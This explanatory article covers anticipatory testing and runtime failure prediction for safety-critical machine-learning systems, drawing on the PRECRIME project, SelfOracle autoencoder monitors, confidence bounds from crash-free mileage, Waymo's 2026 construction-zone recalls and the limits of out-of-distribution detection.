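# Anticipatory testing of safety-critical systems: predicting failures while the system runs

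## Why tests before release cannot cover everything a system will meet

Anticipatory testing moves part of software testing from before release to the time of use. A monitor runs alongside the system, estimates whether the system can handle its current situation, and raises an alarm before a failure happens. The research project PRECRIME set out the full form, in which the alarm also triggers new tests and a repair. Researchers have tried the prediction step mostly on simulated cars, and less often on road recordings, drones, taxiing aircraft and robot arms.

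All of these are examples of safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. A failure here means that the whole system violates a requirement, as when a car leaves the road. Engineers have long tested such systems under formal standards, including IEC 61508 for electronic safety systems in general and ISO 26262 for cars. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) describes these standards as requiring a hazard analysis, a documented design, verification of each component and a final test of the complete system. The standards were developed for code that people write line by line. The paper cites an analysis of car software in which about 40% of the standard safety methods did not apply to machine-learning models.

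### What an offline test consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one to steer a car, engineers record a person driving and pair each camera frame with the angle of the steering wheel at that moment. Training runs the frames through the network, compares the resulting angles with the person's, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference, many thousands of times. The network comes to respond to whatever patterns in the images predict the angle, without anyone writing rules about lane markings. In one steering network that Mohseni and colleagues mention, these patterns were lanes, road edges and parked vehicles. Robot arms can learn in much the same way from recorded demonstrations, with camera images and joint positions as input and motor commands as output. A commercial driverless car is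 more complicated and combines networks with other sensors, maps and ordinary code.

Offline testing means running the system on chosen inputs or simulated scenarios before release and checking the results. Each test needs an input, a run and a test oracle, which is the procedure that decides whether the result is acceptable. In the simplest test of a steering network, the input is one recorded frame, the run is a single pass through the network, and the oracle compares the output angle with the human driver's. A more realistic test uses a simulated scenario that sets the road's bends, the time of day and the amount of rain. The network drives the car in closed loop, so each steering command moves the car and changes the next frame, and the oracle checks at each step whether the car is still in its lane.

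Testers of ordinary code can measure how thorough their tests are by counting the statements and branches exercised. This count is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input passes through the same arithmetic. Testers cannot try every input either. A grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256^10,000 possible values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of those images are noise that no camera would record, but the ones that matter are still far too many to list. In principle, mathematical proof could replace sampling, but Mohseni and colleagues note that formally verifying a deep network is NP-hard (no known method stays fast as the problem grows) and conclude that complete testing is not feasible for images and video. Testers therefore rely on a sample of situations, which can support only statistical claims.

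### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a car fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ failures per mile, and that each mile is independent of the others. The probability of driving n miles without a failure is then e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5% and solve for λ:

λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a car drives n miles without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n per mile. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less than once per 100 million miles, a developer therefore needs about 300 million miles without a failure. A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 100,000 miles a year, would take about 30 years to drive that far. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to roughly 4.74/n, and the developer needs about 474 million miles.

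Figures from Waymo, the largest source of public data on driverless cars, illustrate the rule. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its cars drove 67.1 million of those miles in Los Angeles without a crash that caused a serious injury or death, so the upper bound there is about 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. They had no such crashes in Atlanta either, but they drove only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper bound is 0.35 per million miles, above the human benchmark of 0.22. A fleet that crashed as often as Atlanta's human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having no such crashes over that distance. Waymo does not yet report a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for the result to be statistically significant.

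The formula also assumes conditions that real fleets struggle to meet. One is that the software stays unchanged, but Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), cautioned that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing. Waymo pools the miles of all its releases because splitting them would weaken the statistics. Pooling seems reasonable for judging whether the fleet has reduced injuries so far, but the pooled miles are much weaker evidence about a release that went out last week. Waymo treats the safety of a new release as a separate question, with its own tests before deployment. The miles must also represent the conditions of use. Waymo's crash comparison covers only surface streets, because its freeway miles are still few, and none of its cities in the data gets much snow.

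### The freeway closures of 2026

The easiest condition to overlook is that miles must be independent of each other, and a series of incidents in 2026 shows why they are not. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists thirteen occasions, on just three dates, when driverless Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones. Cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs once on April 11 and five times on April 19. The other seven occasions were all on May 18 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Every car in the fleet runs much the same software, so if one car mishandles a scene, the next one to arrive will probably mishandle it too.

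Waymo restricted freeway driving and then recalled 3,871 vehicles. It said the cars had put too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The new software improved recognition, changed the priorities and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in a construction zone. All the affected cars had the software by June 29. Waymo began to resume freeway operations on June 25, and Sataua dates the gradual return of freeway rides to late July.

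On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. According to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from all California freeways, citing repeated incursions into active work zones. Waymo said that the Route 101 encounters involved no injuries or collisions, and it also restricted its freeway driving in other states. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company later recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles.

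This is consistent with the company's good crash record. Over its 271.3 million miles, Waymo calculates 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, found 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. But a system can have an excellent average over all driving and still fail repeatedly in one kind of scene. The closures would not show up in these averages, since they happened on freeways and the November ones ended without a crash.

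Construction zones are a common hazard, and by the summer Waymo had named the category, recorded thirteen examples and changed its software. But the cones, signs, lighting and surrounding traffic can be arranged in so many ways that a test suite can include only some of them. A failure predictor would not necessarily have stopped the cars. If a car recognised the zone but ranked another hazard above it, a monitor designed to detect unfamiliar scenes might not have raised an alert.

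Conventional aviation software has the same limit. In August 2005, a motion-sensing unit on a Boeing 777 restarted near Perth, Australia, with two faulty accelerometers. Its restart procedure assumed that at most one could be faulty, and the autopilot responded to essentially random data with a series of wild excursions. *Runtime Certification* (Rushby, 2008) gives the incident as an example of an assumption that a monitor could not have checked directly during operation, because detecting which components are faulty is not always feasible. Rushby argues that traditional assurance methods have become effective enough that accidents seldom happen under conditions the designers anticipated, and that a broken assumption is a more likely cause. The assumption may have been an oversight from the start, or it may have stopped being true as the surroundings changed.

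The central assumption behind a learned model is that the inputs it meets in use will resemble its training data. Inputs that do not are called out-of-distribution. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) includes novel scenes, corrupted images, data that has drifted over time and deliberate attacks under this term. The paper reviews 136 works on monitoring and describes monitoring as an extension of testing into the period when the system is in use.

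### Checking a rule, rejecting an output, predicting a failure

Tests run during operation lack the oracle used before release, meaning the reference for deciding whether the system's output is correct. On a real road, there is no recorded human steering angle to compare with the network's, and detecting a failure only once the car has left its lane is too late. A runtime monitor is any component that observes a running system and judges whether its behaviour or situation is acceptable. It therefore has to use other evidence. Engineers use runtime monitors for several different jobs, and results for one job do not carry over to another.

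Runtime verification checks whether the system is breaking an explicit rule now. Rushby's example is an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in February 2005 because the tanks feeding them had run dry, even though other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the pumps issued correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the data bus. A rule that the pumps must run "eventually" would not have helped, because however long they stayed off, they could still run later. A rule that the pumps should run at least once an hour can be checked. Such a monitor reports a breach only after it has happened, though a well-chosen rule can be broken long before anyone is in danger.

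Another job of a monitor is to reject a single unreliable output, such as a steering angle or a reading of a traffic sign. Many networks attach a probability to each answer, and a monitor can reject answers with a low probability. Mohseni and colleagues warn that this does not guarantee that the monitor will catch the errors, because in deep networks the probability does not fully represent the uncertainty.

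A failure predictor must estimate whether the whole system will violate a requirement some seconds from now. The time between its alarm and the failure is the lead time. This differs from checking outputs one by one, because a wrong output often does no harm. Take a car with 85 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane and a network that steers 20 times a second. If one bad angle shifts the car 2 centimetres to the left, the following angles bring it back. If every angle carries the same small bias, the car crosses the line after 43 frames, or just over two seconds, although no single angle looked bad enough to reject. In practice the drift can also speed up. Careful drivers seldom stray towards the edge of a lane, so recordings of their driving contain few views from there, and the network's errors may grow as the margin shrinks. The A340 is the opposite case, because its commands were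 correct while the aircraft was failing. Rushby concludes that monitors should check properties close to the safety of the whole system, since the individual parts may all be meeting their own requirements.

Monitors also differ in what they can access. A black-box monitor uses only the model's inputs and outputs, and perhaps its training data, so it can work with a component whose supplier keeps the design secret. A white-box monitor also uses the model's internals, such as the intermediate values its layers compute.

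### Counting hits and false alarms

To score a failure predictor, researchers usually cut recorded drives into short time windows and note whether a failure followed each one. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 windows.

| | Failure followed | No failure followed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alarm | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that the predictor caught, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that preceded a failure, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The false alarm rate is the share of safe windows with an alarm, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Some papers count whole runs instead of windows, which can change all three figures for the same predictor.

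Most predictors produce a score, and the alarm sounds when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false alarm rate. AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false alarm rate, summarises the predictor over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failing window scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 when every failing window scores higher than every safe one. For example, if two failing windows score 0.9 and 0.6 and three safe ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the failing window scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

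Precision, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare failures are. If only 5 windows had ended in failure, alongside the same 950 safe ones, the same predictor would catch 4 of the failures and still raise 95 false alarms. Its precision would fall to 4%, while its recall, false alarm rate and AUROC would not change. Failures are usually far more common in test sets than in real driving, where even a low false alarm rate adds up to many false alarms over long hours.

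## The idea of anticipatory testing

The software-testing researcher Paolo Tonella proposed the full form of anticipatory testing, in which the alarm also starts new tests and a repair. He developed the idea in PRECRIME, a project he led at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano, with European Research Council funding from January 2019 to 2024. The name comes from Philip K. Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report", in which a police unit called Precrime arrests murderers before they kill, guided by mutants called precogs who can see the future. In *The Research Challenges of the ERC Project PRECRIME*, Tonella (2018) compared the precogs to a monitor that he called a self-assessment oracle, and the police unit to the automatic tests and repairs that the monitor would set off.

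The website of the PRECRIME project, *Self-assessment Oracles for Anticipatory Testing*, defines a self-assessment oracle as a component that estimates how confident the system can be of handling a new execution context. An execution context is the environment and the state of the system, for example a wet road at night and a car already close to the edge of its lane. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, the project aimed to find and fix a bug before it caused any failure in the field.

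The plan covered more than cars. One of Tonella's examples is a pair of pricing programs. One sets its price 1% below the lowest, and the other charges 27% extra on the grounds that its service is more reliable. Each rule is sensible by itself, but if these two are the only sellers and keep reacting to each other, every round multiplies the price by 0.99 × 1.27, or about 1.26, and after ten rounds it is almost ten times as high. A tester who examined either program alone before release would find nothing wrong, because the problem comes from the context in which the program runs.

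### The planned loop

For example, a car whose steering network was trained on dry roads in daylight might enter a town at dusk just after rain, when oncoming headlights reflect off the road. The monitor compares the camera images with those the system has processed before and lowers its confidence estimate because the new images differ.

In Tonella's plan, low confidence triggers software that builds a model of the new context. A description such as "wet surface, low light, oncoming headlights, sharp bend" is easier to vary usefully than a raw camera frame. The software can also compare the description with those of contexts it has already tested. In this example, it might find that earlier tests covered bends and traffic well but did not cover reflections.

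A test generator then produces cases that concentrate on the poorly tested part, such as brighter and dimmer reflections on bends of different sharpness. This approach was partly a response to earlier methods, in which other researchers had made networks fail by changing a single pixel or translating a road scene into different weather. Tonella asked how anyone would know whether such examples could affect a real drive. A test built around a scene that the car has just met is much more likely to matter, if the model describes the scene correctly.

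Each new test needs an oracle, and the existing checks, which the plan calls properties, may not suit the new context. A rule that the car must stay in its lane is wrong when cones close half of the lane. Tonella illustrates the problem with two small programs. One subtracts y from x and checks that the result differs from x. If both numbers are 0, the answer is right but the check fails, which is a false alarm. The other should return the larger of two numbers, and it checks that the result is at least as large as the first number. If a fault makes it always return the first number, it returns 0 when given 0 and 1, and the check misses the fault. A further check against the second number would catch it. In an existing method, automatically generated tests exposed checks that were too strict, planted faults exposed checks that were too weak, and a person then rewrote them. PRECRIME was to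 find and correct such checks automatically.

If the system fails the new tests, the loop synthesises a candidate patch, strengthens and validates it, and then releases it. In ordinary code a patch changes some lines, while in a neural network it may mean retraining. Validation matters because a patch that passes the few tests that exposed a fault can easily break something else.

### The confidence formula

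Tonella proposed one formula for the estimate that drives the loop:

confidence = (1 − novelty) × (1 − failure probability)

With a novelty of 0.4 and a failure probability of 0.1, confidence is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. If novelty reaches 1, confidence is zero whatever the failure probability.

The slides do not derive the formula, but there is a reading under which it follows from the rules of probability. Let novelty be the probability that the context is of a kind the system has never learned to handle, and let confidence be the probability that the system copes. Then

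P(copes) = P(familiar) × P(copes if familiar) + P(new) × P(copes if new)

The proposed formula is the first product alone, so it assumes that the second product is zero and the system fails in every new context. Real networks often do better. If this one coped with half of all new contexts, its chance of coping would be 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. For a monitor, underestimating this chance is safer than overestimating it, but it leads to more false alarms.

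The formula works less well if the failure probability already accounts for whatever is new in the present context. The chance of coping is then 0.9, and multiplying it by 0.6 counts the novelty twice.

The two factors are also hard to estimate separately. Novelty detectors usually produce a distance from the training data, and someone has to decide which distance counts as a novelty of 0.4. Engineers estimate failure probability from past behaviour, which is least informative where novelty is high. The product also hides the reason for low confidence. A novelty of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.4 also give 0.54, but here the road resembles the training data and the car often fails on it, so a model of the new context would add little. The freeway closures of 2026 may have been of this kind. If so, only the failure probability could have given a warning. It therefore seems better for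 a monitor to report both numbers than their product.

### Whether this is still testing

Tonella asked whether this is still software testing and gave an argument on each side. The argument against is that a network can learn the wrong behaviour even when programmers have implemented it and its learning algorithm correctly, so the code contains no bug. The argument in favour is that the system still deviates from its intended behaviour, which is what testers have always looked for. On this view, the fault may be the training data or the learning algorithm, and fixing it may mean retraining.

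For a safety-critical system, it seems better to count failures caused by gaps in the training data as well as those caused by code, since a wrong turn endangers a passenger equally in either case. Testers then have to work from the system's goals instead of its code. Tonella's example is an airport-cleaning robot that has to keep its battery charged and avoid obstacles. One real fault made it collide only when its battery was below 3% and obstacles lay in its path. An automatic search for difficult surroundings was very unlikely to find this fault when it targeted only one of the two goals, but likely to when it targeted both.

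Monitoring alone is less clearly a form of testing. Testing normally means running a system on inputs chosen to learn something, and a monitor that only records how a car drives does not involve choosing inputs. Testing in the usual sense begins when low confidence leads to new test cases.

| | Offline testing | Anticipatory testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When it runs | Before release | During use, when confidence is low |
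| What selects the inputs | Testers, recorded data or a search through possible scenarios | The context that the running system has just met |
| What the oracle judges | Whether the result of a test is acceptable | Whether the system can probably handle its present context, and then whether the results of the new tests are acceptable |
| What comes out | Passed and failed tests, and an estimate of reliability | An alarm, passed and failed tests near the present context, and a validated patch |

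Anticipatory testing cannot replace offline testing. The monitor needs a record of tested contexts to recognise an untested one. It also selects cases that are likely to cause problems, so their failure rate does not indicate how often the system fails in general.

### Testing in the field

Running tests outside the laboratory was an established practice long before PRECRIME. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of software testing in robotics, uses "field-based testing" for test cases that run in the production environment or derive from it. In *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques* (2021), Bertolino, Braione, Tonella and colleagues reviewed 79 studies published between 1989 and 2017. They call a test in-vivo if it runs where people use the software, and ex-vivo if developers run it in-house with data from the field. Their "offline" tests also run in the field, on a separate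 copy of the system, whereas *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) follows the more common usage, in which offline testing takes place before deployment.

Developers who test in the field often do so because they cannot reproduce every setting in-house. *A Framework for In-Vivo Testing of Mobile Applications* (2020), a PRECRIME publication, presents a tool that tests Android apps in the field because the number of possible configurations grows exponentially and some are unavailable in-house.

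Earlier work also tried to anticipate failures. Of the 72 studies that Bertolino and colleagues could classify by strategy, 63 aimed only to anticipate failures, 5 only responded to failures that had happened, and 4 did both. Most start their tests after a definite event, such as the installation of a new module or a change of configuration. A self-assessment oracle can start tests when only the system's surroundings have changed, for example when a car drives into fog. PRECRIME also planned a repair step. In an earlier version of that step included in the survey, Gu and colleagues tested automatically generated fixes for Java errors in an isolated copy before applying them, but their method starts only after an error has occurred.

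Plebani's *Online Testing for Proactive Adaptation* describes another forerunner, a method for systems assembled from web services. It tests the services alongside their normal use to collect more data for predicting failures, whereas PRECRIME uses predictions to decide when to test. *Self-adaptive Testing in the Field* (Silva, Bertolino and Pelliccione, 2022) reviews related work in which the testing strategy itself adapts to the context.

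Anticipatory testing shares field testing's hardest problem, which is running a test without disturbing the system in use. Bertolino and colleagues found that this problem remains largely unsolved. A tester of ordinary software can often copy the program's state and test the copy, or undo the test's effects afterwards. But nobody can undo a collision, so the new tests for a car have to run in simulation, and the quality of the resulting patch depends on how closely the simulator matches real roads.

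### Failure prediction for servers and hardware

Computer operators were also predicting failures well before PRECRIME. In the university lecture *Proactive Fault Management*, Salfner (2010) defines online failure prediction as identifying situations that will probably evolve into a failure, using data collected while the system runs. The evidence is often a symptom inside the machine. For example, a program with a memory leak keeps taking up memory without releasing it, so free memory shrinks steadily before the crash. Operators can monitor up to 4,200 variables on a real system, but they can usually measure and process no more than five in real time for predictions one to five minutes ahead. After an alarm, they can move the work to another machine, lower the load, restart the program or prepare a repair to shorten the interruption. Salfner estimates that such methods could improve availability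 by up to a factor of ten, but warns that frequent wrong predictions can reduce it.

Restarting a server frees leaked memory, but restarting a steering network that wasn't trained on snow doesn't help it drive on a snowy road. Its weights are the same after the restart. PRECRIME's plan therefore needed new tests and a patch, which a server operator can often do without.

In both fields, it is harder to predict a failure than to recognise that something is unusual. *A Survey of AIOps in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers AI for running IT systems, reports that the limitations of failure prediction have led most researchers to work on anomaly detection, the recognition of unusual behaviour. Many self-assessment oracles make the same compromise by detecting unusual scenes.

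Chip testing comes closer to the sequence that PRECRIME planned. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) describes tests for defective chips in the field. These tests can run periodically or after events such as those that health monitoring detects, so a warning sign can trigger a test, as in anticipatory testing. The task is simpler, though, because engineers can work out in advance what a healthy chip should return, and the result is a finding about one piece of hardware, not a change to the software of a whole fleet.

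Prognostics is the branch of engineering that predicts when a part will stop working as intended, usually by estimating its remaining useful life. Suppose a bearing vibrates at 2.0 millimetres per second, the vibration grows by 0.5 every 100 hours, and engineers replace the bearing at 4.5. It then has about 500 hours left. This forecast works because the damage builds up and does not reverse. A fixed neural network does not wear out. A car that uses one may be close to failing at a tunnel entrance and safe a minute later, with no change in its software, so the network has no remaining life to estimate.

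Preventing failures leaves less failure data for both prognostics and anticipatory testing. A maintenance crew that replaces bearings early seldom records how they fail, and if a car stops after every alarm, nobody finds out which alarms were right.

### What the project built

The project's final report, CORDIS's *Self-assessment Oracles for Anticipatory Testing*, describes considerable work on testing before release. The researchers built a taxonomy of real faults in neural networks from forum discussions, code changes and interviews with developers. They then wrote DeepCrime, a tool that plants similar faults so that testers can see whether their tests catch them. DeepMetis generates more inputs that expose the planted faults. DeepJanus searches for pairs of nearly identical conditions where the system handles one but fails in the other, and DeepHyperion maps the combinations of features,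 such as light and road shape, that lead to failures.

The project produced two kinds of self-assessment oracle for use during operation. One measures how far an input deviates from the training data, as does SelfOracle, the monitor that Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) developed in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The other measures how uncertain the network is about its output. A bad reading from either kind triggers safe disengagement, in which the automated system gives up control in an orderly way.

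CORDIS calls this self-healing, which overstates what disengagement does. It may protect the passengers, but it leaves the fault in the software. The final report describes no system that went from an alarm to new tests and then to a released patch. PRECRIME's publication list includes separate work on several of the missing stages.

| Stage in the 2018 plan | Work in the final report and publication list |
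| --- | --- |
| Estimate confidence | Monitors based on unfamiliar inputs and on the network's uncertainty |
| Model the new context | Maps of the features that lead to failures, for use by developers |
| Generate tests near it | Generators for use before release, and simulated tests close to real drone flights |
| Adapt the properties | A tool that improves the checks in program code |
| Synthesise and validate a patch | A study of repair methods for neural networks |
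| Release the patch before a failure | None |

Time is probably one reason for the gap. In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) obtained warnings several seconds before simulated cars left the road. A single test in a driving simulator can take several minutes, according to *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025). A car that raises an alarm therefore has to stop, hand over to a person or use some other fallback before a patch is ready. The patch can help only on later trips or in other cars.

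For a large fleet, that could still help a great deal. Twelve of the thirteen construction-zone entries in Waymo's recall report came at least eight days after the first. If a monitor had flagged the first scene and a sound patch had followed within a week, the patch would have been in place before the other twelve. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the incidents of November 2026 suggest that even a patch engineers prepared over several weeks did not cover every closure.

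Naziri and Stocco have since connected prediction to test generation, although only for use before release. Their tool, Foresee, starts with a simulated drive that ended safely and uses the movements of the car and the surrounding traffic to find near misses. It then cuts out a short scene around each one, changes the type or steering of the nearest vehicle, and runs the scene again. Foresee exposed 38% more failures than SelfOracle and more than twice as many as choosing moments at random. This supports one premise of the PRECRIME loop, that searching around a warning is a good way to find faults, though only for collisions in one simulator. Foresee does not repair the faults.

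Grewal and colleagues use the term "anticipatory testing" more narrowly than the 2018 plan does. In their experiments, a monitor predicts failures while a car drives in a simulator, and the intended response is to disengage or activate another safety mechanism, not to create new tests or patches. The term thus has a broad sense, the whole loop from low confidence to a released patch, and a narrow sense, the prediction alone. It is clearer to call the narrow sense "failure prediction" and keep "anticipatory testing" for the loop. Nearly all the experiments concern failure prediction, and good warnings from a monitor are not evidence that a system can generate the right tests or repair itself in time.

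## Recognising unfamiliar inputs

One warning sign that a driving network may soon fail is that the camera images no longer resemble its training data. SelfOracle, a black-box monitor that Stocco and colleagues developed in the PRECRIME project, checks for this. It needs only the live images, plus recordings of nominal driving, meaning driving in conditions that the network learned from and handles reliably.

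### How SelfOracle scores an image

SelfOracle contains a second neural network, called an autoencoder, whose only task is to reproduce its input. The first half compresses an image into a much shorter list of numbers, and the second half rebuilds the image from that list. The list is too short to store every pixel, so the autoencoder has to rely on patterns that recur in its training images, such as the colour of the road and the height of the horizon. If all of those images come from nominal driving, it rebuilds similar scenes well and usually does worse on heavy rain or darkness.

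The novelty score is the mean squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

d(x, x′) = (1 / WHC) × Σ (x[c][i, j] − x′[c][i, j])²

W and H are the width and height in pixels, C is the number of colour channels (usually three), and the sum runs over every pixel in every channel. SelfOracle smooths the score over several frames and raises an alarm when the smoothed score exceeds a threshold fitted to nominal driving.

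The score depends on both how many pixels differ and how much they differ. Take a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white. If thin fog leaves every pixel wrong by 0.1, the score is 0.01. If the autoencoder instead rebuilds everything correctly except a traffic cone, and the cone's 50 pixels are each wrong by 0.8, the score is 50 × 0.64 / 10,000 = 0.0032. The fog scores about three times as high, although the cone may matter more for the car's safety.

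An autoencoder of this kind rebuilds one image at a time. A sequence-based version predicts the current frame from only the preceding ones. For example, it might use frames 1 to 3 to predict frame 4, and the score is the difference between the prediction and the real frame 4. This version could in principle also react to unusual motion, such as a car sliding sideways past familiar scenery. Stocco and colleagues tested four single-image autoencoders and one sequence-based network, an LSTM (long short-term memory), which carries information forward from earlier frames.

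### The simulated drives

The experiment used the Udacity driving simulator and three publicly available steering networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network drove on three tracks in eight conditions, for a total of 72 simulations of two laps each, at up to 30 miles per hour. One condition matched the training data. Four each added one change (a day-night cycle, rain, snow or fog), and three combined the day-night cycle with one type of weather. The conditions changed gradually. The rain, for example, varied between 100 and 10,000 simulated particles per second over a 60-second cycle. A failure was a collision or a departure from the road, after which the simulator put the car back and the drive continued.

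In one drive with DAVE-2, the novelty score stayed low in sunshine. It rose moderately in light rain, when the car no longer kept to the centre of the road, and passed the threshold in heavy rain at night, when the car drove off the road.

Stocco and colleagues report that SelfOracle predicted 77% of failures, up to six seconds ahead, with a false alarm rate of 1% in nominal conditions, but their detailed results show that the two percentages come from different settings. A variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that learns a probability distribution over its compressed lists, predicted 77% of failures when the threshold was set for a false alarm rate of 5%. Its actual false alarm rate in nominal conditions was 4.6%. With the threshold set for 1%, it predicted only 56% of failures.

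The table combines the results for the three steering networks. Recall, precision and false alarms are for the 5% setting, except in the last column. "Changed conditions" are the seven with darkness or bad weather, and recall and precision refer to these.

| Monitor | AUROC | Recall | Precision | False alarms, changed conditions | False alarms, nominal conditions | Recall at the 1% setting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
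| Variational autoencoder | 0.92 | 77% | 28% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 56% |
| Simple autoencoder, one hidden layer | 0.91 | 72% | 30% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Deep autoencoder, five layers | 0.91 | 56% | 30% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 11% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.86 | 4% | 19% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0% |
| LSTM, sequence-based | 0.92 | 10% | 31% | 0.7% | 0% | 4% |
| DeepRoad | 0.80 | 33% | 12% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 21% |

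For DAVE-2 alone, the variational autoencoder had a recall of 0.76, a false alarm rate of 0.134 in changed conditions and a precision of 0.33, so about two in three alarms were false. Some of these may have come while the car was driving badly without quite crashing, and those warnings might still have been useful. Even so, a car that stopped at every alarm would have stopped about three times for each failure it had a chance to avoid.

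A model can have a high AUROC and still miss most failures. The LSTM ranked dangerous windows above safe ones about as well as the best autoencoder did, but it caught only 10% of failures because the threshold fitted to its scores in nominal driving was higher than most of its scores before a failure.

DeepRoad, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, also measures how far new images are from nominal ones. It first passes each image through a network trained to classify photographs and reduces the output to three numbers. At the 5% setting, it detected fewer than half as many failures as the variational autoencoder, with a slightly lower false alarm rate, and it needed far more computation. DeepRoad's developers had not released their code, so Stocco and colleagues wrote their own version and gave it five times as many reference images as the original used. The gap in detected failures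 is probably too large for the reimplementation alone to explain, but the comparison used only one simulator and one set of weather effects.

### What the lead time depends on

To measure lead time, Stocco and colleagues scored windows at different times before the failure. Performance fell only slightly, even about six seconds before it. They caution that this may be partly because conditions on the tracks were designed to worsen smoothly. Six seconds is a tenth of the 60-second cycle, so the rain at the time of the alarm was often nearly as heavy as at the crash. A sudden hazard, such as a spilled load around a bend, would give much less warning.

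The researchers also scored the alarms on recordings, so no car slowed down or stopped in response. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the failures, but nobody knows how many of those a car could have avoided.

Another limit of the SelfOracle experiments is that they could hardly show how often a monitor of this kind misses failures in familiar surroundings. The researchers trained the steering networks until they could drive several laps in nominal conditions without a failure, so the failures came from darkness and bad weather, which also made the images unfamiliar. The experiments are still a fair test of whether SelfOracle detects bad weather in time. Grewal and colleagues later used SelfOracle as their black-box baseline when they tested monitors based on a network's own uncertainty.

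### When novelty and danger come apart

SelfOracle's alarm is based on the inference that an unfamiliar scene is probably unsafe. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways this inference can fail. A model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, so the alarm is false. It may also make a mistake on an input that closely resembles its training data, and a novelty detector will then raise no alarm.

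Even a perfect novelty detector can miss many of a network's errors and raise many false alarms. As an invented example, suppose a car meets 900 familiar scenes and 100 unfamiliar ones, and its network mishandles 5% of the familiar scenes and 40% of the unfamiliar ones. That makes 45 + 40 = 85 errors. A detector that flags exactly the 100 unfamiliar scenes catches 40 of these errors, or 47%, and its other 60 alarms are false.

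Guérin and colleagues ran a similar test on real image classifiers, using the known labels to simulate a perfect novelty detector. In the most favourable case, the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects the classifier had no label for, so every answer on them was wrong. Even then, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in at least half of the experiments. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were brightened, blurred or deliberately manipulated versions of ordinary ones. Brightening the images reduced one classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so a monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

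Errors on familiar inputs can come from the training process. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a traffic-sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the designers planned for. A rare European sign may appear in too few training images. The detector may also fail to learn a sign because of the training settings the engineers chose. Comparing new images with the training images might reveal the Chinese sign and perhaps the rare one, but it would not help with a sign that is common in the training images and that the detector never learned.

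Both papers are mainly about components that classify or detect objects, and a single error in such a component need not make the whole system fail. The size of the gap for a whole vehicle has to be measured on vehicles, or at least on the parts that steer them.

### Runways seen from the air

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) trained an aircraft-landing network to locate the runway in synthetic images and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. The network made an error on 20% of them. A simple novelty monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are), and rejected the image if any of these values was extreme compared with the training set.

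The monitor caught about a fifth of the network's errors. It also rejected a further 15% of the test set, images that the network had handled correctly. The network had made errors on 21% of the rejected images and 20% of all images, so on this test set the monitor did hardly better than rejecting images at random.

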